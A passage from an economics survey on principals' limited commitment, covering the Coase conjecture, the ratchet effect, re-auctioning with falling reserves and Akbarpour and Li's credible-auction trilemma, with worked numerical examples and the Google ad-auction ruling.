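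Von Stengel and Zamir found that, in two-player games, the whole set of equilibrium payoffs a player can get by committing is at least as high as the set she can get when both players move at once. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

### Commitment has to be observed

A commitment changes the agent's behaviour only if he knows about it. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) recount that Thomas Schelling, in 1960, required a commitment to be irreversible and the other side to learn of it reliably. They tested the second requirement with a game in which neither side has private information. The principal chooses S or C, and then the agent also chooses S or C. The table lists the principal's payoff first.

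| | Agent chooses S | Agent chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Principal chooses S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Principal chooses C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the principal and the agent choose at the same time, C is better for her whatever he does. He chooses C too, and she gets 3.20. If she moves first and he sees her choice, she can choose S. His best reply is S, and she gets 4.80.

Now suppose that the agent sees the wrong choice one time in a hundred. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage. If the agent is certain that the principal will choose S, he will treat any sighting of C as an error and reply with S. But then she does better to choose C and get 6.40, so she cannot be certain to choose S in equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomising, she chooses C and he ignores what he sees.

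Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) objected in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out random strategies. In this game, the principal can choose S with probability 0.99 and C with probability 0.01. When the agent sees C, it is equally likely that she chose C or that he has seen an error, so he is indifferent between his replies. If he chooses S about 49 per cent of the time after seeing C, and always after seeing S, she is indifferent as well. She expects about 4.78, nearly as much as with perfect observation. Van Damme and Hurkens proved that an equilibrium of this kind always exists when the noise is small. There is also a third equilibrium, close to the one in which both choose C, so predicting what people will do also requires a way of selecting among the equilibria.

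Huck and Müller had 40 students play the game for five rounds at each of three noise levels, and no two students met twice. With 1 per cent noise, 13 of the 20 principals chose S in the first round and 19 in the last, and 18 of those 19 received the reply S. With 10 per cent noise, 7 chose S in the first round and 14 in the last. Without noise, the number fell from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller attributed mainly to boredom. Noise made the students slower to use the first-mover advantage but did not remove it.

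Bagwell's agent observes the principal's choice for free, but sometimes observing it takes money or effort, such as reading a long document. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) considers two rivals, such as lobbying groups, who spend money to win a prize. The second can pay a small amount to see how much the first has spent. If the first does not randomise, the second can work out her spending without paying to see it. The first knows that the second will not look, so she spends what she would have spent if both had moved at once. This happens however small the cost of looking. She cannot avoid it by randomising, because one level of spending is always strictly best for her.

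The same reasoning applies to the cottage if the seller's promise to charge 3 in both summers is in the small print. A buyer who is sure that the clause is there will not read it. The seller could then leave it out, cut the price after a refusal, and earn 5 instead of 4.8. Buyers can work this out, so they will not expect the clause.

The result changes if chance affects what the agent can see. A long jumper who looks at how far her rival has jumped learns something she could not have deduced from the rival's best effort. Morgan and Várdy showed that in such tournaments commitment keeps its full value if the cost of looking is small enough. In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), they extended their negative result to standard models of firms competing in prices or quantities, but found that commitment regains its value if the players are boundedly rational, for instance if they choose better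 actions more often than worse ones without always choosing the best. Looking is then worthwhile because the other player may have made a mistake.

Other variations also favour commitment. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the second contestant choose how accurate a signal to buy, and finds an equilibrium in random strategies that fully preserves the value of moving first. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) allows several leaders and followers, and proves that, except in games with exceptional payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise survives when the noise is small. The case against commitment is therefore strongest when one choice is strictly best for the principal and everyone can calculate it exactly.

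### Where commitment comes from

Reputation, delegation and enforceable contracts are possible sources of commitment, but each may provide only part of what full commitment requires.

A seller who deals with a long series of buyers may refuse to cut her price because later buyers would hear of it and hold out for the same. Cutting the price for one buyer brings in 1, so she will hold firm only if she expects to lose more than 1 on the others. Nothing binds her to hold firm with the last buyer, and she has no later sales to protect. Since the last buyer will expect a cut whatever she did before, she has no reason to hold firm with the buyer before him either, and the same reasoning leads back to the first. Reputation therefore works best when the series has no known end or when buyers are unsure what kind of seller they face.

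She could also hand the cottage to a broker with orders never to charge less than 3. This helps only if she cannot change the orders. After a refusal, she and the low type would both gain from a rental at 0.9, and so would a broker who works on commission.

A court can enforce a contract if someone complains and can prove the breach. But the buyer would welcome the seller breaking her promise to keep the price at 3, so he will not sue. This is renegotiation, in which the parties agree to replace an existing contract. According to the MIT notes, the revelation principle fails when renegotiation is possible.

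A promise to charge less is easier to enforce. Suppose the buyer's value for the second summer is drawn afresh and he does not know it during the first. The seller can charge 3 for the first summer and sell the second in advance for its average value of 2.6, earning an expected total of 5. If she later asks for more, the buyer can take her to court. Laffont and Tirole cite earlier work that found a similar pattern in regulation, where the best mechanism with commitment is fully efficient from the second period on if the agent's type is drawn anew each period.

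### Enforcers are players too

Courts and brokers have interests of their own. Hurwicz (2007) took the title of his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to guard wives because nobody could trust the guards.

Hurwicz distinguished the legal strategies, which a mechanism allows, from the illegal ones, which people can carry out although the rules forbid them. In what he called the "true game", players choose from both. He therefore rejected the common claim that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself. By definition, no player gains by switching to another legal strategy, but a player may still gain by switching to an illegal one. Somebody also has to carry out the outcome. A pension law, for example, needs an agency that can check claims and collect the money.

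Cutting the price is an illegal strategy for the cottage owner. Suppose she deposits 2 with a lawyer, who must give it to charity if she cuts the price. A cut would bring in 1 and cost her 2, so she won't make it as long as she expects the lawyer to do his job. But she could offer him 0.5 to ignore the cut, and both would gain. If a second lawyer were hired to watch the first, she could bribe him too. If every enforcer needs another to watch him, enforcement requires infinitely many of them.

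Hurwicz thought this was too pessimistic, citing what he called "casual empiricism" about the many rules that people largely obey. Some rules can be enforced without a guardian, for example by a device that slashes the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some people, whom he called intervenors, want to uphold the rules and have the power to influence others. Voters can dismiss officials who tolerate corruption. Ambition can also help. Hurwicz described an agency whose members passed a share of their bribes to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting operation that advanced their own careers.

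He also imagined three guards in a circle, each watching the next, with the first watching the third. This ends the regress only under his condition that watching a guard keeps him honest. If the three can agree to share the treasure, the circle does not protect it.

Hurwicz considered a mechanism successfully implemented if the equilibrium outcomes of the true game are those that its designers wanted. A stronger standard would require every illegal strategy to be worse than some legal one whatever other people do. He thought the weaker standard more reasonable, because a person who normally obeys the law may not find it worthwhile when everyone else is breaking it. Some mechanisms may fail even the weaker standard in a particular society, and he suggested Prohibition as an example.

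Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, reviewed Hurwicz's theory and proposed to describe enforcement with curb sets instead. A curb set is a collection of strategies that contains all of a player's best replies whenever he expects the others to stay within it. A game may have several curb sets, and which one people settle into can depend on what they expect of each other. For example, a lawyer who is incorruptible in a town where people report bribes may be useless as an enforcer in a town where they do not.

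## Principals who cannot bind their later offers

Economists have worked out the consequences of binding a principal only to her current terms most fully in three cases: a seller tempted to cut her price, an employer tempted to demand more, and an auctioneer tempted to offer an unsold object again.

### Selling a durable good in two periods

A customer buys a durable good, such as a plot of land or a software licence, only once. Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, argued that the only seller of such a good may have no market power, because she competes with her own later offers. Once the customers who will pay a high price have bought, she gains by lowering the price for the rest. Customers foresee the cut and wait for it.

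Suppose the seller has no costs and faces many customers who each want one unit, with values spread uniformly over [0,1]. She can sell in two periods, and everyone counts a gain in the second period as 0.8 of the same gain in the first. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985) point out in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* that the calculation is the same for a single buyer whose value the seller does not know.

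If she can commit, she charges 0.5 in both periods. Half the customers buy at once, and she earns 0.25.

If she cannot commit, she will want to cut the second price. After half the customers have bought at 0.5, the others have values between 0 and 0.5, so her best price is 0.25. The cut would add 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05 to her profit if no customer expected it. But a customer with value 0.6 who expects it will wait, because he gains 0.1 by paying 0.5 now and 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 by paying 0.25 later.

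To find the equilibrium, let c be the lowest value at which a customer buys in the first period. The customers who remain have values between 0 and c, so the second price is c/2 and half of them buy, which earns her c²/4. The customer with value c must be indifferent between paying the first price p and waiting:

c − p = 0.8(c − c/2), so p = 0.6c.

Her total profit is therefore

0.6c(1 − c) + 0.8 × c²/4 = 0.6c − 0.4c²,

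which is largest at c = 0.75. She charges 0.45 and then 0.375, and earns 0.225. The table gives the results of other first prices.

| First price | Lowest value that buys at once | Second price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.200 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.222 |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.222 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.200 |

She loses a tenth of her profit because she cannot commit. Customers' total surplus rises from 0.125 to 0.1625, since prices are lower and more of them buy.

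With a general discount factor δ, the same steps give a profit of (2 − δ)²/(4(4 − 3δ)). This equals 0.25 when δ is 0, because nobody cares about the second period. It also equals 0.25 when δ is 1, because the seller can then wait until the second period without losing profit and charge 0.5, with no later chance to cut the price. The last period therefore gives her some commitment power, which weakens as that period gets further away.

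### The Coase conjecture

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the same calculation for 200 periods and a discount factor of 0.99. It gives an opening price of 0.115 and a profit of 0.058, less than a quarter of the 0.25 that a committed seller earns.

Nancy Stokey solved the case with no last period in the early 1980s. A market in which the highest remaining value is v is a scaled-down copy of the original market. So there is an equilibrium in which the seller always sells down to the same fraction g of the highest remaining value, and a customer always accepts a price up to the same fraction k of his own value. The customer who is just willing to buy satisfies

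v − kv = δ(v − kgv),

and the seller's best choice requires δg² − 2g + 1 = 0. The solution is k = √(1 − δ) and g = 1/(1 + k). Her opening price is k/(1 + k), and her profit is half of that.

The discount factor depends on how often she can change the price. Suppose everyone values a gain one year from now at 0.8 of the same gain today.

| Price changes | Opening price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.309 | 0.155 |
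| Once a month | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| Once a day | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| Once an hour | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Trade also speeds up. Half the customers have bought after four weeks if the price changes daily, and after six days if it changes hourly. The Coase conjecture is that, as the time between price changes shrinks to zero, the opening price falls to cost and everyone who values the good above cost buys, in Coase's phrase, "in the twinkling of an eye."

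Gul and colleagues proved the conjecture for any demand when costs are constant, there is a continuum of customers, and customers' strategies are stationary. Strategies are stationary if, whenever a price is lower than all earlier ones, who accepts it depends only on that price. Under these conditions, the seller's opening price is below any given price above cost if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

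If every customer values the good above its cost, the price falls to the lowest value instead. In one of their examples, half the customers value the good at 3 and half at 1, and the discount factor is 1/2. The seller charges 2 in the first period and 1 in the second. A customer who values the good at 3 gains 1 by buying at 2. Buying later would gain him 2, which he discounts to 1, so he gains nothing by waiting. If the discount factor were 0.9, the seller could charge only 1.2 in the first period. In markets like this one, the equilibrium is generally unique, and it is stationary even if the modeller doesn't assume so.

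Stationarity matters when some customers' values are as low as cost. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1989 that the seller can then keep her price high in non-stationary equilibria. *Auctions with Limited Commitment* (Liu, Mierendorff and colleagues, 2019) explains that customers in these equilibria expect a slowly falling price, and if the seller ever departs from it, they expect the rapid collapse that Coase described. Departing would therefore cost her nearly all her future profit, so she keeps to the expected path. As price changes become frequent, these equilibria can give her any profit between zero and 0.25. However, they require all customers to change their expectations together, and the theory gives no reason to select them over the Coasian equilibrium.

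The result also depends on the assumptions about costs and customers. Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, found that when faster production costs more per unit, a seller without commitment still produces more at every moment than one with it, but more slowly than would be efficient. Her rising costs partly substitute for commitment, because customers know she cannot flood the market tomorrow. The result also changes when the set of customers is small and known. If one customer values the good at 3 and another at 1, a patient seller can refuse to go below 3 until the first has bought. He then gains nothing by waiting, because the price will not fall until he buys.

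The Coase conjecture also implies that the seller's inability to commit improves efficiency, since everyone who should have the good gets it at once. This may fail if customers learn about the good as others buy it. *Coasian dynamics and endogenous learning* (2026) finds that in this case sales without commitment are too few and too slow, and that commitment would help.

### The ratchet effect

A durable-goods seller learns from refusals that the remaining customers have low values. In the ratchet effect, an employer or regulator who deals with the same agent repeatedly learns from good performance that the agent can do more, and is tempted to demand it. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed this effect in 1985 for a planner who revises a firm's incentive scheme after seeing its output, and in 1988 Laffont and Tirole analysed it for the regulator described earlier. According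 to Skreta's *Optimal Auction Design under Non-Commitment* (2013), researchers in this literature were the first to notice that the revelation principle fails when the principal can change the rules later.

Suppose an employer hires a worker for two years to make parts. The worker is equally likely to be fast or slow, and the employer cannot tell which. She can see how many parts he makes. Neither of them discounts the second year.

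| Per year | 80 parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Fast worker's cost of effort | 1 | 4 |
| Slow worker's cost of effort | 4 | 8 |
| Value to the employer | 16 | 19.5 |

If the principal can commit, her best offer in both years is 4 for 80 parts or 7 for 100. A slow worker makes 80 and breaks even. A fast worker gains 3 from either option, so we can assume he makes 100. She earns 12 a year from a slow worker and 12.5 from a fast one, so her average profit over the two years is 24.5.

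Now suppose she can set the second year's pay after seeing the first year's output. If the worker makes 100 parts, she knows he is fast, and next year she will ask for 100 parts and pay 4, which just covers his effort. If he makes 80, she will think he is slow and offer 4 for 80 parts, from which a fast worker gains 3. A fast worker who makes 80 parts in both years therefore gains 6, so she has to pay him at least 10 for 100 parts in the first year.

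At that price a slow worker would make 100 parts too. He would gain 10 − 8 = 2 in the first year and quit before the second. She cannot prevent this by paying more for 80 parts, because the fast worker's gain from hiding his speed would rise by the same amount. If w is the first year's pay for 80 parts and x the pay for 100, the fast worker reveals his speed only if x is at least w + 6, and the slow worker stays honest only if x is at most w + 4.

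So both workers make 80 parts in the first year. (She could separate them by giving a slow worker no work that year, but she would lose more than she gained.) In the second year she has no later demands to make, so she can offer the original pair of wages, and the fast worker makes 100. Over the two years she earns 12 + 12.25 = 24.25. The fast worker leaves some of his capacity unused in the first year because the employer would use it against him if he revealed it.

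A principal who deals with many agents at once may have a reason not to exploit what they reveal. In *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), if she breaks a promise to agents who have revealed their types, the others will stop revealing theirs. The more she still has to learn, the more she loses by exploiting what she knows. The paper considers only a particular class of contracts. The best of these pay agents early for their information, but a mechanism outside the class might do better.

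When a seller auctions several identical objects one after another and sets each reserve price as she goes, bidders have strong reasons to hide their values in the early rounds, according to *Optimal Reserve Prices in Sequential Auctions with Imperfect Commitment*. Some stay out of those rounds even though their values exceed the reserve price.

### Auctions of goods that did not sell

Myerson's optimal auction requires the seller to keep the object for good if no bid reaches the reserve price, but sellers often offer it again. Skreta cites a finding that the American government re-auctioned 46.8 per cent of the oil and gas tracts on which it had rejected the high bid. McAfee and Vincent recall in *Sequentially Optimal Auctions* (1997) that regular visitors to Christie's wine auctions in Chicago saw the same rare bottles in auction after auction.

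McAfee and Vincent analysed a seller who can keep auctioning an unsold good but can commit only to the current reserve price. If bidders' values are uniform on [0,1], a seller with full commitment would set a reserve of 1/2. Without that commitment, bidders expect her to lower the reserve after a failed auction, so those with values slightly above 1/2 will wait. As the time between auctions shrinks, the first reserve approaches about 0.31 with two bidders, whereas it approaches zero with one buyer. But the later reserves fall so quickly that her revenue approaches what she would earn with no reserve.

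With two bidders, the seller's expected revenue is 1/3 instead of 5/12. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, she recovers at most a tenth of the difference if she can keep an unsold object off the market for a year after each failed auction, and at most a twentieth if she can keep it off for only six months.

The loss is large only when there are few bidders. With five, a committed seller expects revenue of 0.672 and a seller with no reserve expects 0.667, because competition raises the price almost as much as the reserve would have.

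The U.S. Forest Service cuts the reserve price by 10 per cent each time it re-auctions an unsold tract. McAfee and Vincent calculated that, with auctions every six months and interest rates of 3 to 10 per cent, such a slow decline would be optimal only if there were essentially one bidder. They suggest that the agency may be guarding against collusion, which their model leaves out.

Skreta allowed the seller to use any selling procedure in each of two periods, and proved that auctions with falling reserves are optimal when bidders are alike. With two bidders, uniform values and a discount factor of 0.8, Skreta's formulas give a first reserve of 0.47 and a second of 0.33. A bidder enters the first auction only if his value is at least 2/3. The seller's expected revenue is about 0.39, more than the 1/3 from an auction with no reserve, because she can commit to the reserve in the final auction.

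Both models leave open whether a seller with no deadline could earn more in some other equilibrium, as Ausubel and Deneckere's durable-goods seller can. Liu and colleagues found that she mostly cannot. With one buyer, the threat of a collapse in which the seller earns nothing supports a high price. With several bidders, her worst outcome is an auction with no reserve, which still earns her money. Suppose two bidders have failed to meet a reserve of 1/2. If she keeps the reserve there, she will never sell. If she removes it, the object goes to the higher of two values that are uniform on [0, 1/2], and she expects to earn 1/6. She therefore cannot keep the reserve at 1/2, whatever the bidders expect of her.

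She could still lower the reserve gradually. Liu and colleagues compared this with an immediate auction without a reserve. A gradual decline delays the sale, which destroys some of the gains from trade, but it gives her a larger share of what is left. With n bidders and uniform values, and a decline that is rapid but not instantaneous, the gain is proportional to 1/(n(n + 1)) and the loss to (n − 1)/(n + 1)². The gain is larger than the loss with two bidders (1/6 against 1/9) but smaller with three (1/12 against 1/8). Liu and colleagues proved that, for a large class of distributions, an immediate auction without a reserve is best with three or more bidders. Liu, Mierendorff and Shi (2023), in *Coasian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions*, showed that when the time between auctions is short, every symmetric stationary equilibrium gives the same revenue as an immediate auction without a reserve,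 even if some bidders' values are as low as the seller's.

### Talking to bidders before the auction

Sellers of companies often ask possible buyers for a rough indication of interest before deciding whether to hold an auction. Yan (2026), in *Pre-auction strategic communication*, models a seller who can commit to the rules of the auction but not to how she uses these indications. If she holds the auction, she gives up another option, such as a private sale.

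In Myerson's optimal auction, the seller sets a higher reserve for a bidder she believes to be strong. A bidder who reports a high value makes the auction more likely but also raises his own reserve, so he would prefer that another bidder report a high value instead. Yan found that in symmetric equilibria where higher types send higher messages, each bidder in effect says only whether his value is above a threshold. The seller holds the auction only if every bidder says yes, and she then sets the same reserve for everyone. She always earns less than she would with full commitment.

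A seller who cannot commit to her later offers can do better if a rule stops her from treating bidders differently. Yan showed that with two bidders, a seller who must use a second-price auction with one common reserve is better off than an unrestricted seller, and sometimes earns as much as she would with full commitment. Some principals already face such a rule, since European Union law requires public buyers to treat tenderers equally.

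### Renegotiation and taxes

Renegotiation, where both sides want the change, can undo the monopolist's menu. She sells quality 3 for 8 or quality 1/2 for 1/2, and quality q costs her q²/2. Once a low type, who values quality q at q, has picked the cheap version, she could offer him quality 1 for 0.9 instead. He would gain 0.1, and her profit would rise from 0.375 to 0.4. But a high type, who gains 1 from buying quality 3 for 8, would gain 2.1 by pretending to be a low type and accepting the new offer. The low quality of the cheap version had kept him from pretending, but the monopolist and the low type both want to raise it once the low type has chosen.

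Governments face the ratchet effect when they tax income. If a tax leaves able people some reward for earning more, their incomes reveal their ability. The government would then like to tax them according to that ability, and people who expect this will earn less. Doval and Skreta note that much of the research on taxes that a government will want to keep in place assumes that people's private information is drawn afresh each period. This assumption makes the problem tractable by removing the ratchet effect, since last year's income then reveals nothing about this year's ability.

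### Experiments and field evidence

David Cooper, John Kagel, Wei Lo and Qing Liang Gu tested the ratchet effect in China in 1999, with students and with managers who had dealt with planners at work. Some participants played firms that knew their own productivity, and others played planners who saw a firm's output before setting its terms. Productive firms learned only gradually to hide their productivity by producing as little as unproductive ones. Higher stakes increased this behaviour, as did describing the game as one between planners and managers, though the description mainly affected participants who were managers.

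In a 2011 laboratory study by Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval, workers held back output substantially when one firm faced one worker. The effect nearly disappeared when the experimenters added competition, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

These experiments can test whether agents foresee that a principal will use what she learns, and whether principals do use it. The experimenter decides whether the principal can commit, so the results do not measure how often employers outside the laboratory are free to use what they learn.

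In field data, a researcher can see the prices but not whether the seller was bound to them. Tim Groseclose and Alex Tabarrok tested the Coase conjecture with the prices of electronic books. These books are durable, cheap to copy and hard to resell, and publishers can change their prices quickly. They used the prices of public-domain books as a measure of marginal cost. Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) reports that prices started well above cost, sales continued over many periods, and prices sometimes rose.

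Groseclose and Tabarrok ruled out rising costs and a small number of buyers as explanations. Tabarrok thinks that publishers can commit to a price, while Groseclose prefers a model by Simon Board and Marek Pycia in which buyers can leave for good, for example by choosing another book. Those who would gain little from waiting leave at once, so the seller has no low-value customers to cut the price for and keeps it high without any commitment.

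New customers may also matter, since Gul and colleagues call the absence of new demand central to their analysis and new readers keep entering the book market. The test is strong evidence that the conjecture does not describe this market, but it does not establish that publishers can commit.

### Why modellers assume commitment anyway

The assumption of full commitment is convenient, and Doval and Skreta point out that it also identifies the highest payoff a principal could get. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) uses that payoff as a benchmark to measure how much of the committed seller's revenue a seller without full commitment can obtain.

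The upper bound from assuming commitment is enough to show that something cannot be done. Myerson's two traders cannot always trade when both would gain, even with a fully committed mediator, so they cannot do so with one who is not. The bound is also informative when it is close to what the principal actually gets, as in an auction with five bidders. It is much less informative about a seller who can change her price every month, because she earns 0.06 and the bound is 0.25. The commitment solution can also mislead anyone who wants to predict behaviour, since in it the durable-goods price stays at 0.5 and the fast worker makes 100 parts from the start.

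The assumption is more plausible when the principal has some way to commit herself. Jeremy Bulow showed in 1982 that a monopolist can avoid Coase's problem by renting out her good instead of selling it. In the two-period example, using the good in the first period only is worth 0.2v to a customer with value v. The seller rents it out for 0.1, half the customers accept, and she earns 0.05. In the second period everyone is in the market again, so she sells the good at 0.5 and earns 0.25, which is worth 0.2 in the first period. Her total is 0.25, the same as with commitment. This works only if the customers are anonymous. If she can recognise those who rented in the first period, she will charge them more in the second, as the cottage owner did, and renting then replaces Coase's problem with the ratchet effect.

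She could also promise to refund the difference to earlier customers if she cuts the price. Suppose half the customers have bought at 0.5. A cut to p would bring in p(0.5 − p) from new customers and cost 0.5(0.5 − p) in refunds. Since p is less than 0.5, she would lose money, so she keeps the price at 0.5 and earns 0.25. A court can enforce this promise because the earlier customers have a reason to sue, whereas the cottage owner's only buyer welcomed the cut.

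## Principals who can break the rules of the current mechanism

An auctioneer runs a sealed second-price auction and receives bids of 10 and 6. The winner should pay 6, but she tells him that the other bid was 9.9, and he pays that because he cannot see the other bid. She would gain nothing from this lie in a first-price auction, because the winner pays his own bid.

The sellers who cut their prices in later periods kept to the terms they had already announced, but an auctioneer quoted in *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) did not. He ran second-price auctions in Connecticut and admitted charging a trusting customer the full amount of the customer's bids, even when the runner-up had bid much less.

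With two bidders, values uniform on [0, 1] and no reserve price, a seller with full commitment expects to earn 1/3 from either a first-price or a second-price auction. If bidders in the second-price auction expect her to charge the winner his full bid, they will treat it as a first-price auction and bid half their values. She then expects to earn 1/3 if she does charge the full bid, but only 1/6 if she is honest and charges the second-highest bid. An honest seller who cannot prove her honesty would therefore do better to run a first-price auction.

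### Safe deviations

In Akbarpour and Li's model, the auctioneer telephones the bidders one at a time. A bidder knows what she told him, what he answered, whether he got the object and what he paid, but nothing about her other calls. She has promised to follow a plan σ, which says whom to call, what to say, who wins and at what price. Write o₁(σ; t₁, t₂) for everything bidder 1 observes if she follows σ and the bidders' types are t₁ and t₂. Another plan σ′ is a safe deviation if, for every t₁ and t₂, there is a type t₂′ such that

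o₁(σ′; t₁, t₂) = o₁(σ; t₁, t₂′),

and the same is true for bidder 2. In words, each bidder can explain what he saw by supposing that she was honest and that the other bidder had some possible type. Charging the winner 9.9 is safe because the other bid might have been 9.9. Charging him 11 is not, because the second-highest bid cannot exceed his own. The explanations that satisfy different bidders need not agree with each other.

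A mechanism is credible if the auctioneer expects to gain at least as much from following the promised plan as from any safe deviation. The definition follows Hurwicz's account of incentive compatibility, in which participants cheat by misstating their own preferences, but applies to an auctioneer who cheats by misstating other people's.

The principal can also cheat during the conversation. Suppose she passes a seller's price on to a single buyer for a 10 per cent commission. When the seller asks for 100, she can quote the buyer 120 and keep the extra 20 if the buyer accepts.

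### The auction trilemma

Akbarpour and Li looked for credible auctions among the optimal ones, meaning those that earn the seller the most on average when bidders may stay away. They call an auction static if each bidder sends a single sealed message without learning anything about the others first, and strategy-proof if every bidder has a dominant strategy. Their main result assumes that

- bidders' values are private and independent, and all come from the same distribution,
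- v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), the expression from Myerson's analysis, rises with v,
- only the winner pays.

No optimal auction is static, strategy-proof and credible at once, but for any two of these properties, a familiar format with the right reserve price has both.

| Optimal auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
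| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

Each format is essentially the only optimal auction with its pair of properties. The proof for the ascending auction also assumes a finite number of possible values, a fixed order for breaking ties, and an auctioneer who makes a plain take-it-or-leave-it offer once that is the only step left. The Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, is also credible, but it is neither static nor strategy-proof.

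If losers may also pay, more static auctions become credible. Each bidder chooses one sum to pay if he wins and another if he loses, and the auctioneer picks the winner who brings in the most. All-pay auctions belong to this class if the object costs the seller nothing to provide.

### Why the first-price and ascending auctions survive

In a first-price auction, every safe deviation that sells the object charges some bidder his own bid. The rules already give the auctioneer the highest bid, so no safe deviation earns her more. Conversely, suppose a bidder in some other static auction would pay 5 or 7 for the same message, depending on what the others sent. The auctioneer would always tell him that he owes 7. In a credible static auction, the winner's price can therefore depend only on his own message.

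The ascending auction still works when the auctioneer can break the rules, because she never learns how high the winner would have gone. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0,1] and the reserve is set at its optimal level of 1/2. Bidder 2 drops out at 0.6, so the rules require her to sell to bidder 1 for 0.6. She could pretend that bidder 2 is still in and push the price up to 0.7. But she knows only that bidder 1's value is above 0.6, so he would stay in with probability 0.3/0.4 = 3/4. Her expected revenue would be 3/4 × 0.7 = 0.525, which is less than 0.6. In a sealed second-price auction with bids of 0.8 and 0.6, she would know that bidder 1 would pay 0.79.

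The general proof is by contradiction. If the auctioneer had a profitable safe deviation, she could announce it openly and nobody would behave differently, because a bidder's best reply to any safe deviation is to stay in until the price reaches his value. The announced version would then earn more than the optimal mechanism, which is impossible.

The argument holds only if the auction is optimal. Suppose there is no reserve and bidder 2 drops out at 0.2. If the auctioneer invents rival bids up to 0.5, bidder 1 stays in with probability 0.5/0.8, so expected revenue is 0.31 instead of 0.2. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out such "chandelier" bids. With a reserve of 1/2, inventing bids above the reserve lowers the auctioneer's expected revenue.

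In the optimal ascending auction, the auctioneer quotes different prices to bidders whose values have different distributions. When one value is uniform on [0,1] and the other on [0,2], she must keep the stronger bidder's price 0.5 above the weaker one's. She therefore sometimes sells to the weaker bidder for less than the stronger one had offered. Akbarpour and Li proved that she will keep to these prices even if she speaks to each bidder privately by telephone.

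These results also limit the revelation principle. In a direct mechanism, the auctioneer learns every value before she sets the price. If the bidders have dominant strategies, the winner's price must depend on the other reports, so she can raise it by claiming that those reports were higher. A modeller who examined only direct mechanisms would wrongly conclude that a seller has to give up either credibility or dominant strategies, and would miss the ascending auction, which has both.

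### Reopening the sale

Akbarpour and Li's auctioneer must close the sale once she has collected the bids. McAdams and Schwarz (2007) and Vartiainen (2013) studied auctioneers who make no such commitment and can start another round of offers, using what they learned from the last one. Such an auctioneer can exploit even a first-price auction by rejecting the winning bid and asking for more. Bidders would notice a second round, so Akbarpour and Li's model suits sellers who care about getting caught, while the other approach suits sellers who do not.

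### A seller whose cost is private

*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the first-price auction is no longer credible if the seller has private information of her own. In the paper's example, each of two bidders values the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. Under the optimal first-price auction, a seller with cost 0 accepts bids of 1 or 5/3, and a seller with cost 0.7 accepts only bids of 2. A high-value bidder who faces the seller with cost 0 is willing to bid 5/3 because he then wins with probability 3/4 and gains 1/3, for an expected gain of 1/4. Bidding 1 gives him the same expected gain, since he wins with probability 1/4 and gains 1.

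Suppose the seller has cost 0 and bidder 1 has just bid 5/3. If she follows the rules, she earns 5/3. Instead she tells bidder 2 that her cost is 0.7 and that she will accept only 2. He agrees half the time, and otherwise she still has the first bid, so she expects

½ × 2 + ½ × 5/3 = 11/6.

Neither bidder can detect this, because each knows only the reserve she told him. In equilibrium, bidder 1 expects the trick and bids less, so she earns less than if she could commit to the rules. In this example she could avoid the problem by demanding 2 whatever her cost, which would earn her as much as commitment would. When values and costs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best reserve depends on her cost, and no static auction is both optimal and credible.

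The ascending auction still works because, once bidder 1 has accepted a price, the seller does best to follow the rules by asking whether bidder 2 will beat it and then returning to bidder 1. The Dutch auction may fail because the last bidder does not know that the others have declined. The seller can then offer him a lower reserve and tell him that he is lucky to have met a low-cost seller.

Publicly announcing the reserve price makes the first-price auction credible again. Banchio and colleagues note that the auctioneer could still strike a deal with one bidder before the announcement, and that the ascending auction is also resistant to such deals.

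### Google's advertising auctions

Online advertising gives auctioneers good opportunities to cheat, because the auctions finish in milliseconds and each bidder sees only his own results. Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 trade newsletter that reported that some online auctioneers raised the price floor of a second-price auction after the bids had come in.

The court record on Google's search advertising is stronger evidence. The Department of Justice (2024) quoted testimony from Google executives in its closing slides. Adam Juda, a vice president, accepted that a "tuning" adjusts the weights in the auction formula and can affect prices. Jerry Dischler, who ran Google Ads, agreed that Google had "pricing knobs" for search advertising. The judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had raised the prices of text ads through "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks to its ad auctions" (quoted in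 AdExchanger's *Noteworthy nuggets from the 286 page search antitrust ruling against Google*). He rejected the government's claim that Google also had a monopoly in the wider market for search advertising. Google argued that advertisers care more about the return on their spending than about any particular channel.

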